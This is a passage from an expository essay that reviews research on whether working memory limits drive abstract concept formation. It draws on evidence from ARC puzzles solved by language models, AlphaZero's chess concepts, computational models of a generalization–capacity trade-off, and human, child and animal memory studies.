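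Puzzles can provide a more direct test, because researchers can ask people and models to explain their answers. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 easier puzzles of this kind, each of which tests a basic concept such as inside and outside, top and bottom, or same and different. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an early test in which people got 91 per cent right and the language model GPT-4 got 25 per cent.

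Later models did much better, which raised the question of how they found their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested three models designed to reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words, and people judged the rules. Some correct grids came with rules that did not use the concept the puzzle was about.

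This is possible because a few examples rarely fit only one rule. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the shape at the top", but in every example grid the top shape is also the smallest. A model that keeps the smallest shape will get these grids right and fail only on a new puzzle where the top shape isn't the smallest. Both rules describe real features of the example grids. A structured world can therefore leave learners with a choice of concepts, and people and models may choose differently.

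One weakness of the method is that a model's written rule may not describe how it produced the grid, just as people are sometimes wrong about how they reached a decision. Another is that the human rules came from an earlier study that had collected them only for puzzles people had solved, so there were no human rules for wrong answers to compare with the models'.

Still, the written rules give some evidence of which concepts a model used. A score counts only correct grids, so even a perfect one would not settle that question.

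### Learning from human text

It is hard to use language models as evidence that concepts follow the structure of the world, because the models learn from text that people wrote. People have already divided the world into dogs, mortgages and birthdays, and their sentences reflect those divisions. A program predicting the next word of a sentence about mortgages needs to learn what people mean by "mortgage", even if it would not otherwise need the concept.

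The same problem affects the comparisons between vision and language models. People wrote the captions, chose the categories, and took the photographs, usually of things they had a word for. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did, so some of the agreement comes directly from human language. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough reason to expect agreement on broad categories.

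When a language model and a person share a concept, they have not discovered it independently, because the model learned from text that people wrote. The model may have learned a concept that people formed because their working memory is small, even though its own context window holds a million tokens. Differences between models and people are somewhat more informative, because they arise despite this training.

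A fairer test needs learners that get their information from somewhere else, such as world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) argues that all sufficiently capable world models of the same environment should arrive at the same representation. It reports some evidence for this, though the design of the networks limited how closely their representations matched.

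### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. It could examine far more positions before each move than a person can. If it had formed none of the concepts that human players use, those concepts would look like products of human limits or human tradition.

AlphaZero formed some familiar chess concepts without being taught them. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked whether simple formulas could recover such concepts from the activity inside the network. The formulas recovered many, including which side has the more valuable pieces, how safe the king is and how freely the pieces can move. These concepts are useful to any strong player because of how chess works. For example, a side with more powerful pieces usually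 has better chances.

This kind of search can find only concepts that the researchers already have in mind. It also can't prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves, because information may be present in a network without affecting what it does.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. They developed a way to extract such concepts from the network and chose positions that illustrated each one. In a study with four top grandmasters, all four got better at solving these positions.

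The study was small and covered only concepts that the researchers had managed to extract and illustrate, so AlphaZero may have others that people could not learn. But players with ordinary human memories could at least partly grasp the new concepts, so working memory limits alone can't explain why human players had not already found them.

Chess seems to have led two very different learners to some, but not all, of the same concepts. But chess is a small domain with exact rules and a clear winner, so it is much easier to tell which concepts are worth having there than in medicine or politics.

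## The case that general concepts cause the memory limit

The explanations so far take the small size of working memory as given, but that size is puzzling. People store a lifetime of experiences in a brain with billions of neurons, yet they lose track of five or six coloured squares. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that people can hold so few things at once because their concepts are so general. On their account, representations that work for new cases are also easy to confuse with one another, so people can use only a few at once.

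The George in the title is George Miller, who noticed similar limits in three quite different tasks and suspected the resemblance was a coincidence.

### Squares that share their parts

The main example is a version of the coloured-squares memory test in which the experimenter asks about the square in one particular place. A brain could represent the squares in two ways. A conjunctive code has a separate unit for every combination, such as red in the top left corner. A compositional code has one set of units for colours and another for places, and the brain links a colour to a place when needed.

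With 20 colours and 25 places, the conjunctive code needs 500 units and the compositional code needs 45. Adding ten shapes raises these totals to 5,000 and 55. The compositional code is also much quicker to learn. If squares appear at random, a learner needs about 3,400 of them, on average, to see every combination of colour and place, but only about a hundred to see every colour and every place. Someone who knows the parts can represent a purple square in the top left corner without having seen one there.

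When there are several squares, the active units don't show which colour is in which place. A red square on the left and a green one on the right use the same four units as a green square on the left and a red one on the right. To tell these displays apart, the brain has to keep temporary links between colours and places. Psychologists call the problem of forming these links the binding problem. This fits Oberauer's finding that people remember the words on a list but mix up their positions.

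People also represent similar things in similar ways, which is another source of confusion. Someone who learns that red berries are poisonous will be wary of orange ones too, because the representations of red and orange overlap. But because of that overlap, a little noise can turn a memory of red into a memory of orange.

Frankland and colleagues measure the risk of confusion by counting the positions in which two codes differ. Suppose 1,000 items each have a code of 1,000 ones and zeros. If the codes ignore similarity, even the closest two can differ in 500 positions. (The paper's formula gives 991, but that is a general upper bound that these codes can't reach.) If the codes keep the items in order along a line, the closest two differ in only one position, so a single error can turn one item into its neighbour. Building each code from two halves, one for colour and one for place, also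 roughly halves the smallest difference, because two red squares differ only in the half for place.

### The cost of a little similarity

In one simulation, the researchers gave each item one of 256 values on each of two features. They gave nearby values similar codes and varied how far the similarity spread. In a generalization test, the simulated system had to judge which of two items was closer to a third. In an identification test, it had to pick out a particular item from a set of up to 256.

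When the similarity hardly spread, the system could identify any of 256 items, or 8 bits of information. As the spread increased, generalization improved for a while, but identification got much worse. It fell to about 3 bits at most, enough to tell eight items apart, whatever the size of the set. Each item's features stayed correctly grouped throughout the simulation, so a failure of binding can't explain the result.

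The trade-off depends on noise. Without noise, the system does best on both tests when similarity hardly spreads. The researchers discovered this by accident, when an earlier simulation with no added noise still showed the trade-off because the computer rounded off very small numbers. They found the same pattern on the most precise machine they had, and concluded that no physical system could be precise enough to avoid the trade-off. They may be right, but they left the full analysis of how much noise causes the trade-off for a later version of the paper.

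### Miller's three tasks

The second simulation was a small neural network that did versions of the three tasks Miller compared. Its codes imitated those of grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves through space. Frankland and colleagues assumed that the brain represents colours, tones and numbers in a similar way. On each trial, the network strengthened the connections between units active together, which linked each colour to its place. The researchers then gave it a place, let its activity settle, and took the nearest colour as its answer.

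The network made almost no mistakes with up to three or four coloured squares and did much worse with more, as people do. Its memory for each colour also became gradually less precise as the number of squares grew. It therefore reproduced the main evidence for both sides of the dispute over whether working memory has a fixed number of places or a shared resource.

In the second task, people learn a numbered set of tones, then hear them one at a time and give the number of each. They can transmit about 2.5 bits this way, and so could the network. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps people, and it hardly helped the network either. *A tradeoff between generalization and perceptual capacity in recurrent neural networks* had already connected this puzzling result in people with generalization. Adding very high and very low tones to the set makes people worse at identifying the ones in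 the middle, as it did the network.

The third task is to say how many items are in a display. People are fast and nearly always right up to three or four items, and beyond that they become slower and less accurate. The network was nearly perfect up to three items, and beyond that the number of steps it took to settle rose much as people's response times do.

One network can do all this, which is impressive, but the limits it reproduces are not really a single number. People can remember three or four squares, while 2.5 bits is enough to tell five or six tones apart. A network of this kind can also store more patterns if it has more units, so the results depend on its size as well as its codes. Frankland and colleagues gave it only as many units as an efficient code requires. This is a reasonable choice if brains are efficient, but a brain could use more neurons for the same colours and places.

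*No Coincidence, George* proposes that the same trade-off limits language. In "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased hid", a listener has to keep three similar nouns apart until hearing their verbs, and most people fail. The paper's newest version gives equal prominence to the number of tasks a person can do at once.

### The trade-off in formulas

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, worked out the trade-off exactly for a simple case. Their system treats two items as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and as unrelated otherwise. Let b be the share of all possible items within that distance of a given item. For colours on a colour wheel, a b of 0.1 means that the system treats a tenth of the wheel as similar to any given colour.

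For generalization, the system sees two random colours and has to say which is closer to a third, the probe. If exactly one of them is similar to the probe, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), that one must be closer and the answer is right. If both are similar, or neither is, the system has to guess. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

2b(1 − b) + ½[b² + (1 − b)²] = ½ + b − b².

This is highest when b is 0.5, at 75 per cent.

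For identification, the probe is one of the two colours the system has just seen. It is certainly similar to itself, so the system goes wrong only if the other colour is similar too, which happens with probability b, and it then guesses wrongly. Accuracy is 1 − b/2. With n colours, the system has to guess among all those similar to the probe, and accuracy becomes

(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb).

Nurisso and colleagues also give a longer formula for generalization with n items. The two formulas produce these results:

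| Share treated as similar (b) | Items held (n) | Generalization | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 55% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 29% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 48% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 52% | 71% |

With two items, broad similarity helps generalization and hurts identification, as the theory requires, but with eight items the narrower code is better at both. A system that often must compare many things at once should therefore have narrower concepts, and the trade-off is strongest for systems that mostly deal with two or three.

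The identification formula also implies a kind of capacity limit. If the system had to identify each of its n items in turn, the average number correct would be n times the accuracy, which can never exceed 1/b. This limit is two items when b is 0.5, four when b is 0.25 and ten when b is 0.1. When b is 0.25, generalization with two items is 69 per cent, not far below the maximum. A human-like limit of four is therefore compatible with good generalization, but the theory doesn't explain why b should be 0.25.

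### Finite resolution

The formulas assume that the system can't tell how dissimilar two things are once they are far enough apart. Nurisso and colleagues call this finite resolution, and without it the trade-off disappears.

Suppose similarity falls off very steeply with distance, as exp(−100d), and the two colours are at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 from the probe. Their similarities to it are about two billionths and a tenth of a trillionth. The first is about 22,000 times larger, so a perfectly precise system would almost always choose the right colour. It would also rarely confuse two different colours, because even a small difference would greatly reduce their similarity. But if the system rounds everything below one millionth to zero, both similarities become zero and it has to guess. To compare distant things, it then needs similarity to fall off more slowly, which makes nearby things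 harder to tell apart.

This was also the reason for the accident in the earlier simulation. So the theory needs a very mild limit on precision, as well as general concepts, to explain the memory limit.

Finite resolution seems to be common in neural networks. Nurisso and colleagues trained a very small one to compare points on a circle, and it learned to treat all points beyond a certain distance as equally unrelated, although nobody had built this in. Within that distance, similarity fell steadily instead of staying constant. When similarity falls this way and b is 0.5, their formulas give 80 per cent for generalization and 85 per cent for identification, instead of 75 per cent for both. They call the original curve universal because it is the same for any uniform set of items, but it depends on how similarity falls off. Generalization is harder when items are more crowded in some regions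 than in others.

The researchers also trained an image network on photographs of birds. When training gave more weight to judging which species were closely related in evolution, the network got better at that and worse at telling species apart. This is the clearest evidence for the trade-off in a realistic network. Tests of three language models showed only that resolution is finite. The models were worse at judging which of two people was born closer to a given year when that year was far from both birth dates. The researchers have not yet shown the trade-off itself in large vision-language models, although such models do have trouble with several objects at once.

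The formulas also leave out compositional codes. They show how similarity impairs working memory, but the argument about reusable parts still depends on the work of Frankland and colleagues.

### Chunks give up generality

Frankland and colleagues think of Miller's chunks as conjunctive codes. When people meet the same combination often enough, it gets its own code that is very different from other codes, so people can hold it alongside other things without mixing them up. Someone who knows FBI as a unit doesn't have to keep track of which letter came first. But the code for FBI doesn't help with a new string, even one with the same letters in a different order.

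This explains why the runner who learned to recall 79 digits got no better with letters, and why chess masters find mirror-image positions harder to recall. It also explains why chunks take time to form. A dedicated code has to be learned, which is worthwhile only if the combination comes up often, whereas reusable parts work immediately.

If this is right, chunks are easier to hold in memory because they are specific, so they lack the generality that makes abstractions useful. A mind short of memory could then gain room by replacing some of its general codes with more specific ones. This is a serious problem for the argument that memory limits lead to high-level concepts, because that argument assumes chunks are a step towards them.

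A code can stand for one particular arrangement of parts and still apply to many cases, so the conflict isn't absolute. The word "mortgage" stands for a fixed arrangement, so nobody has to put the arrangement together each time, but the word still covers new loans. Frankland and colleagues similarly suggest that learners should form dedicated codes for common things that they can combine to represent many rare ones. But the pressure to save memory explains only why the arrangement gets its own code, so something else must explain why the concept is general.

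Nassar and colleagues use "chunk" in a different sense in their work on blended colours. Their chunks save space by blurring differences, whereas a conjunctive code enlarges differences to prevent confusion. A finding of "more chunking" under memory pressure could therefore support either side, depending on which kind the experiment measures.

### Rival explanations of the limit

In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit*, Soni and Frank (2025) attribute the working memory limit to the difficulty of learning to manage memory. They simulated two connected parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex stores items in separate groups of neurons called stripes. The basal ganglia learn from rewards which items to store, which stripe to put them in and which stripe to read to answer.

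The networks had to remember the colours of several bars, each tilted at a different angle. They received the bars one at a time, then received one of the angles again and had to reproduce the matching colour. Some networks could merge a new colour with the most similar one already in memory and store the blend, losing some precision. Others could only store each colour separately.

Soni and Frank found that networks that could merge colours did better than those that couldn't, even when the latter had more stripes than there were colours to remember. Extra storage didn't make up for not merging because the networks also had to learn how to use it. There are 24 ways to put four items in separate stripes when there are four stripes, but 1,680 when there are eight. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the network stored the colour in a bad place or looked for it in the wrong one. Merging let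 a network reuse the same few stripes, so it got more practice with each.

The journal's reviewers found the simulations convincing. The simulations show that a bigger store is not always better for a learner, which could explain why people did not evolve one. They don't show that the limit is unavoidable, because a different way of learning might make better use of the extra stripes. Recall also got worse with more items in both kinds of network, so merging eased the limit but did not remove it.

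A related study, *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints* (Sathe, Pavlick and Frank, 2025), trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to keep track of several symbols at once. The transformer had no storage limit, because it had full access to everything it had seen. Learning was still harder when it had to track more symbols, even though the sequences were equally complex on the surface. The paper suggests that human limits may also come from a learning bottleneck, but that is a large inference from a single artificial task. Difficulty in learning is also not the same as a limit on what a fully trained system can hold.

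People get a lot of practice using working memory, which is a problem for explanations based on learning. If they lacked a general skill at storing and finding items, the runner's long practice with digits should have helped him with letters too, but it didn't. The learning bottleneck could still matter early in life or over the course of evolution.

A third explanation is based on brain rhythms. According to *Working Memory Capacity*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, neurons that "hum" together form temporary networks. This makes thought very flexible, but it also means that only a few thoughts fit into each wave. The model of bursting neurons by Zhong and colleagues has a similar limit.

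The essay also treats the limit as a drawback that comes with flexibility, so it may be partly compatible with the theory of general codes. Frankland and colleagues point out that dealing with items one at a time is one way to avoid confusing them, and rhythms could be how the brain does this. If so, the need to keep similar codes apart would explain why the brain deals with items in turn, and the length of a wave would help explain how many it can deal with.

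Still, the explanations differ about what should increase capacity:

| Explanation of the limit | What should raise capacity |
|---|---|
| General codes interfere | More specific codes, less similar items or less noise |
| Memory is hard to learn to manage | More practice at storing and finding items, or clearer feedback |
| Few items fit in each brain wave | Longer waves, or less time for each item in a wave |

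An experiment could keep the number of items and the amount of practice the same and vary only how alike the items are. If capacity hardly changed, that would be evidence against general codes as the main cause of the limit. If capacity were much higher for very different items, it would be hard to defend the idea that each wave holds a fixed number of items.

### A reversal or a loop?

Even if general concepts cause the memory limit, limits may still have helped create those concepts. Frankland and colleagues argue that people form general codes because nobody has the time or resources to learn a separate code for every possible situation. This is close to Griffiths's argument about learning from few examples. Their account therefore challenges the idea that a small working memory is the original cause of high-level concepts, but it doesn't show that a mind with no limits would have them.

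It also doesn't rule out a loop, in which concepts cause the memory limit and the limit then helps shape later concepts. A learner with little experience might first form general codes, which would restrict how much it could hold in memory at once. That limit would give it a reason to form dedicated codes for common combinations, and some of these, like "mortgage", could then become parts of new thoughts.

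At present the loop is a better guess than a pure reversal. The simulations give good reasons to think that generality reduces capacity, and the evidence on chunking shows that people get around a small capacity by forming larger units. But we lack evidence that a small memory makes those units more general, and not just larger.

Two experiments could help distinguish the reversal from the original view, that the memory limit causes general concepts, and from a loop in which each causes the other. The first would teach people about the same unfamiliar objects with the same amount of practice, but half the people would learn names built from reusable parts and the other half would learn unrelated names. The reversal predicts that the first group will be better at naming new objects and worse at holding several old ones in mind together. The second experiment would vary only the learners' memory,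 then test everyone on new cases without any restriction. The original view predicts that the restricted learners will generalize better. A pure reversal predicts an effect only in the first experiment, the original view predicts one only in the second, and a loop predicts both.

Researchers could get clean results more easily from artificial networks, because they can change a network's memory without changing what it has to learn. They can also vary how much they reward it for generalizing while keeping its memory fixed.

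Comparing people with good and bad memories would tell us much less, partly because people may differ in noise. In the formulas, a noise level of 0.1 lowers both accuracies from 75 to 70 per cent when b is 0.5. People with less noise would therefore be better at both remembering and generalizing, so the two abilities could go together across a population even if improving one worsened the other within every brain. Comparisons between ages have the same problem, because the reversal predicts that children would hold fewer items as their concepts became more general if nothing else changed as they grew up.

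## Memory capacity and abstraction in people, children and other animals

Comparisons between people are weak evidence, but they are most of what psychologists have. If a tight working memory limit drives abstraction, people with smaller capacities should form more general concepts, other things being equal.

A small memory may also make abstractions harder to form, since a learner has to compare cases to see what they share. Someone with room for two items can compare only one pair at a time, while someone with room for four can compare six pairs. A learner with room for one item might have nothing to compare, and one with room for a thousand might not need abstractions. A finding that people with larger capacities form more abstractions would therefore not refute the theory, because most people might still have less room than they need for these comparisons, but it would not support the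 theory either.

*Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?* (Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues, 2017) models how extra working memory capacity helps learning. The simulated learner keeps a fixed number of guesses about what separates two categories. After each example, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit, replaces the worst with copies of better ones, and tries small changes. Learning got faster as the number of guesses rose from one to 100, with little improvement after about 20. A learner with only one guess still made progress, so extra capacity is useful in this model but not essential.

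### Memory and intelligence in adults

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. A common test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing, works out the rules behind the grid, and chooses the pattern that completes it. This requires some abstraction, because each rule involves only a small part of what is on the page.

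People with larger working memories do better on such tests. Ackerman (2005) found an average correlation of 0.48 between capacity and intelligence across 86 samples. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) describes two further analyses that combined several tests to reduce the effect of measurement error and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85. Squaring the three correlations gives the share of the differences in intelligence that goes with differences in capacity, which is 23, 52 or 72 per cent. The estimates vary a lot, but all go against the simple prediction.

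Engle, Laughlin and colleagues, in *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence* (1999), gave 133 people eleven memory tasks. Scores on tasks that combined remembering with other mental work were strongly related to fluid intelligence, but scores on simple storage tasks were not. The theory that memory limits lead to concepts is mostly about storage, so the large correlations may be weaker evidence for it than they seem.

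Chekaf, Gauvrit and colleagues (2015), in *Chunking in Working Memory and its Relationship to Intelligence*, looked at whether intelligent people are better at finding patterns in what they have to remember. They adapted Simon, an electronic game in which players repeat sequences of coloured lights. To measure how regular each sequence was, they used the output of more than ten billion very simple computing machines. A sequence's complexity is −log₂ m, where m is the share of machines that produce it, so sequences produced by more machines count as simpler. Red-blue repeated four times has a complexity of 22.8, and an irregular sequence of four reds and four blues has 24.9, so the machines produce the regular one about four times as often.

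In an experiment with 183 students, scores on this game had a correlation of 0.43 with Raven scores, almost the same as the 0.44 for a full set of working memory tests. In *Compression in Working Memory and Its Relationship With Fluid Intelligence* (2018), Chekaf and colleagues concluded that memory and intelligence are correlated because of the ability to compress information.

The second experiment by Chekaf and colleagues in 2015, with 107 students, is less convincing on this point. If finding patterns is what matters, Raven scores should correlate much more strongly with memory for regular sequences than for irregular ones, but the correlations were 0.41 and 0.39 respectively. They suggest that people found patterns even in the irregular sequences, which is possible. Even if they are right about compression, they have shown that able people chunk well, not that people chunk more when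 they are short of memory.

### Learning new categories

A category rule is closer to a general concept than a remembered sequence of lights is. In *Working Memory Capacity and Categorization*, Lewandowsky (2011) gave people six problems that psychologists have used since 1961. Each has eight objects that differ in three ways, such as shape, size and colour, and people learn by trial and error which objects belong to category A. In the easiest problem, a single feature determines the category, so every black object might belong to A. The hardest has no useful rule, so people more or less have to memorize all eight objects.

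People with larger working memory capacities tended to make fewer errors on all six problems. If a small memory pushed people towards rules, it should instead have been less of a handicap, or even a help, when there was a rule to find. A single underlying ability was enough to explain the differences between people, and it correlated strongly with capacity.

In *Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks* (2012), Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues used striped patches that varied continuously, which made them hard to memorize one by one or put into words. In two experiments, people with larger working memory capacities learned the categories better, whether they could use a single feature or had to combine two.

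These studies measured how well people learned, but not whether what they learned was general. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* comes closer to testing that. People learned to predict one quantity from another, then made predictions outside the range they had practised. Some had found the underlying rule and could extend it, while others had memorized particular pairs of values, which gave them little basis for predictions outside that range. The people who had found the rule tended to have larger working memories.

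Other researchers have not always found this connection. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* counts at least two papers that link larger capacity to learning rules and at least three that find no link between capacity and strategy. A reviewer and some audience members had suggested to its authors that people with larger capacity might rely more on remembered cases, as the memory theory predicts, but none of the counted papers found this.

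### Does a smaller memory ever help?

The best-known result in favour of a small working memory comes from *Individual differences in category learning* (DeCaro, Thomas and Beilock, 2008). In the study, 71 students sorted pictures of one or two symbols on a coloured square into category A or B. In some tasks, a single feature, such as the symbol's shape, determined the category. In others, three features each counted towards A or B, and the majority determined the category.

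Students with larger capacities needed fewer trials to learn the one-feature categories (a correlation of −0.24) but more trials to learn the majority ones (0.27). Neither effect is large, since capacity accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in each case. DeCaro and colleagues thought that people with larger capacities kept testing complicated rules, while those with smaller capacities soon gave up on rules and learned through a slower, unconscious process.

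Tharp and Pickering (2009) questioned the study's measure of learning, which counted a student as having learned a category after eight correct answers in a row. Any one of three features agrees with the majority in six of the eight possible cases, so a student who looks at only one feature will be right 75 per cent of the time. At that rate, if errors fall at random, it takes about 36 trials on average to get eight in a row by luck. Getting sixteen in a row would take about 395 trials, and each task had only 200 trials. Tharp and Pickering found that people who reached eight often failed to get the next eight right.

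In *When and how less is more*, DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with 30 students from the top and bottom quarters for working memory capacity and used both standards.

| Average trials needed | Small capacity | Large capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, 8 correct in a row | 24 | 16 |
| One feature, 16 correct in a row | 35 | 27 |
| Majority of three, 8 correct in a row | 73 | 97 |
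| Majority of three, 16 correct in a row | 201 | 168 |

Students with a small memory capacity again did better when the standard was eight correct answers (by 0.56 standard deviations), but the large-capacity group did better when it was sixteen (by 0.97). Students who never reached the standard scored 208, so the small-capacity group's average of 201 means that most of them failed.

The researchers also estimated that the small-capacity group relied on a single feature about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the other group. This gives the memory theory some support, because a one-feature rule is a simple generalization that drops detail and applies to many cases. But the small-capacity group's simpler generalizations were wrong a quarter of the time, and the students mostly kept them despite being told about their errors.

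### Children learning grammar

Children seem to offer a better example of a small memory helping someone find the right abstraction. They have less working memory than adults, but people who start learning a language as children usually end up with a better grasp of its grammar than people who start as adults. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990) that children's smaller working memory helps explain this advantage, an idea known as "less is more".

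Some of her evidence came from deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. In a single verb in this language, the handshape can show what kind of object is moving, while the hand's movement shows the object's path and manner of motion. People who had signed from birth used these parts most consistently, followed by those who had started between ages four and six, and then those who had started after twelve. Late learners often treated a complex sign as a fixed whole.

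Newport suggested that adults take in the whole sign and the whole scene, which leaves them too many ways to match the parts. If the sign and the scene each have three parts, any selection of one or more parts of the sign might correspond to any such selection from the scene, giving 7 × 7 = 49 possible matches. A child who takes in only one part of each has one match to consider. That match may be wrong, but only the right matches will keep recurring in other signs.

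This would be real abstraction, because a child who connects one movement with "upwards" can use it in signs for a bird, a car or a person. Jeff Elman's neural networks also seemed to support the idea, but they belong with the evidence on machines.

Experiments with adults have had mixed results. Cochran, McDonald and Parault (1999), in *Too Smart for Their Own Good*, taught adults signs while distracting half of them with a counting task. The undistracted learners did better with what they had practised but were more rigid when adapting the signs to new situations. Kersten and Earles (2001), in *Less Really Is More for Adults Learning a Miniature Artificial Language*, found that adults learned better if they started with small pieces of the language. But starting with small pieces changes what people hear, not how much they can remember, and a teacher could do it for learners with any capacity.

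In *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) describe experiments with artificial languages in which small grammatical words came and went unpredictably. Children tended to impose a rule, while adults more often reproduced the inconsistency. If limited memory explained this difference, distracting adults should make them behave more like children, but it did not in the seven experiments reported in *When do memory limitations lead to regularization?* (Perfors, 2012). Perfors's computer model suggests that forgetting some examples leaves the proportions of the different forms about the same, so a poor memory leads to regular patterns only if the learner already prefers them.

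Tiring adults out seems to help them with one part of language learning. Smalle, Daikoku and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking adults' implicit statistical learning by cognitive depletion*, played people streams of syllables that contained hidden made-up words. In one experiment, with 60 people, those who had first done a demanding memory task recognized more of the words afterwards. In another, with 36, magnetic stimulation that dampened part of the prefrontal cortex had a similar effect. However, participants only had to recognize words, which are chunks of syllables, and did not have to find a grammatical rule.

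Researchers also disagree about the age at which people lose their advantage in learning language. In *A critical period for second language acquisition*, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) analysed grammar test results from about two-thirds of a million people and concluded that the ability to learn grammar stays steady until about 17 and then drops. This fits poorly with Newport's idea, which predicts that the ability declines throughout childhood as working memory grows. A 2022 reanalysis, *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, found a steadier decline for some groups of learners, which fits her idea better.

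It isn't certain that children have less room in memory than young adults. Carruthers (2014), in *Evolution of Working Memory*, notes that children of six to nine manage two items or fewer in some tests where young adults manage three, yet infants of eleven months manage three in another kind of test. The infants saw each item for several seconds and had to concentrate for only one trial. The ability to keep paying attention may be what grows during childhood.

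Newport's hypothesis remains plausible for some kinds of learning. But children also differ from adults in their brains, in the time they spend with a language and in not already knowing another one. The adult experiments were meant to separate the effect of memory from these other differences, but so far they haven't shown that a smaller memory reliably leads to more general grammar.

### Ayumu and other animals

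Animals with good memories and few abstract ideas would fit the theory well, and for a time a chimpanzee called Ayumu looked like an example. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, showed him numerals scattered over a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, he got the whole order right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for university students. Matsuzawa later suggested that our ancestors had given up this kind of memory in exchange for language.

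But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, trained people on the task, and they reached his level. Cook and Wilson (2010) got a similar result in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* Each study trained only two people, but that is enough to show that human memory can be good enough for the task.

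The task may not measure working memory. Ayumu usually finished within about two seconds, which is roughly how long an image can last in sensory memory without attention. On some trials a loud noise distracted the chimpanzee for a few seconds, and it still completed the sequence. Inoue and Matsuzawa took this as evidence of working memory, but Carruthers argues that it suggests longer-term storage, because distraction wipes out what working memory holds. Sensory memory could therefore explain the fast trials and longer-term storage the interrupted ones, and neither explanation requires an unusually large working memory.

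Other animals seem to have about the same working memory capacity as people. A macaque that had to remember a series of positions got the first three right but did no better than chance on the fourth. Monkeys that watched an experimenter put food into two containers could tell three pieces from four but not four from five. Horses could tell two apples from three but not four from six. Carruthers cautions that the macaque may have rehearsed its movements to help it remember, but he thinks a horse is unlikely to have rehearsed anything useful.

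If these estimates are right, capacity can't explain why people think in more abstract terms than monkeys or horses. A limit of three or four items is clearly not enough to produce concepts like "mortgage", though it might be one of several causes in people, who also have language and can teach one another. Carruthers suggests that animals may remember less with the same capacity because they have fewer concepts for grouping items into chunks. If so, having more concepts improves memory performance.

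Results in mice resemble those Engle and colleagues found in people. A mouse that learns one task quickly tends to learn others quickly, and a single general ability explains about 40 per cent of the variation. This ability was unrelated to how long a mouse could remember a choice, moderately related to how many things it could remember, and strongly related to how well it could ignore distractions.

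Most of these tests were not designed to compare species. Carruthers says that researchers have hardly ever given people and animals the same direct test of storage, and until they do, the similarity between a horse's limit and a person's may be partly a coincidence resulting from the methods used.

### Dividing tasks that need no memory

People also divide long tasks into parts, such as laying the table and then making the sauce. The usual explanation is that they can't keep the whole task in mind. Farooqui, Gezici and Manly argue in *Chunking of Control* (2023) that people divide tasks even when there is nothing to keep in mind.

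Their method relies on how people respond when they begin a new part of a task. The first response is slow because they are preparing for the whole part. Changing from one rule to another normally causes a delay, but that delay disappears at the start of a new part. Errors don't increase, and the Stroop effect, the extra time it takes to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, doesn't increase either.

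In the first experiment, sixteen people made quick judgements in runs of ten. For each judgement, they saw two numbers in a coloured frame. A blue frame meant "choose the smaller number" and a green one meant "choose the number in smaller print". The frame appeared together with the numbers, so people could not prepare for a particular judgement and did not have to remember a list of them. Only a faint countdown and a longer pause at the end marked the ten as a run.

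Responses became gradually slower from the second judgement to the tenth, whereas only the first should have been slow if people had treated each run as one unit. Over the same stretch, the delay for changing rules shrank and errors stayed level. In a separate session with coloured words, responses also slowed while the Stroop effect stayed the same. Tiredness should have increased the rule-change delay, errors and the Stroop effect too. Farooqui and colleagues think people were starting new parts at different points on different runs. A later judgement is more likely to begin a new part because there are more ways to reach it, so the average response time rises smoothly.

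In a second experiment, seven people made runs of fifteen judgements in which the rule changed every time. Each person had a different pattern of fast and slow responses, but their combined response times showed the same gradual rise. In the third, 31 people counted silently in threes or fives as they worked. The gradual rise disappeared, and slow responses appeared where each new count began.

The fourth experiment tested whether people take longer to start an easy run than a hard one, as they should if they can prepare a longer stretch when each step is easy. The 23 participants took longer to start the easy runs, probably by between 61 and 200 milliseconds, and showed no sign of dividing them.

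The last result is the most persuasive, because it is hard to see why else an easy task should be slower to begin. The counting experiment is weaker evidence, since the researchers told people where to divide the run, and restarting a count could itself slow a response. Farooqui and colleagues also accept that the limit they found may be related to the limit on working memory. Their results support the view that limited computation leads people to divide tasks, but the parts are only stretches of time that people manage together, which doesn't require forming a concept of them.

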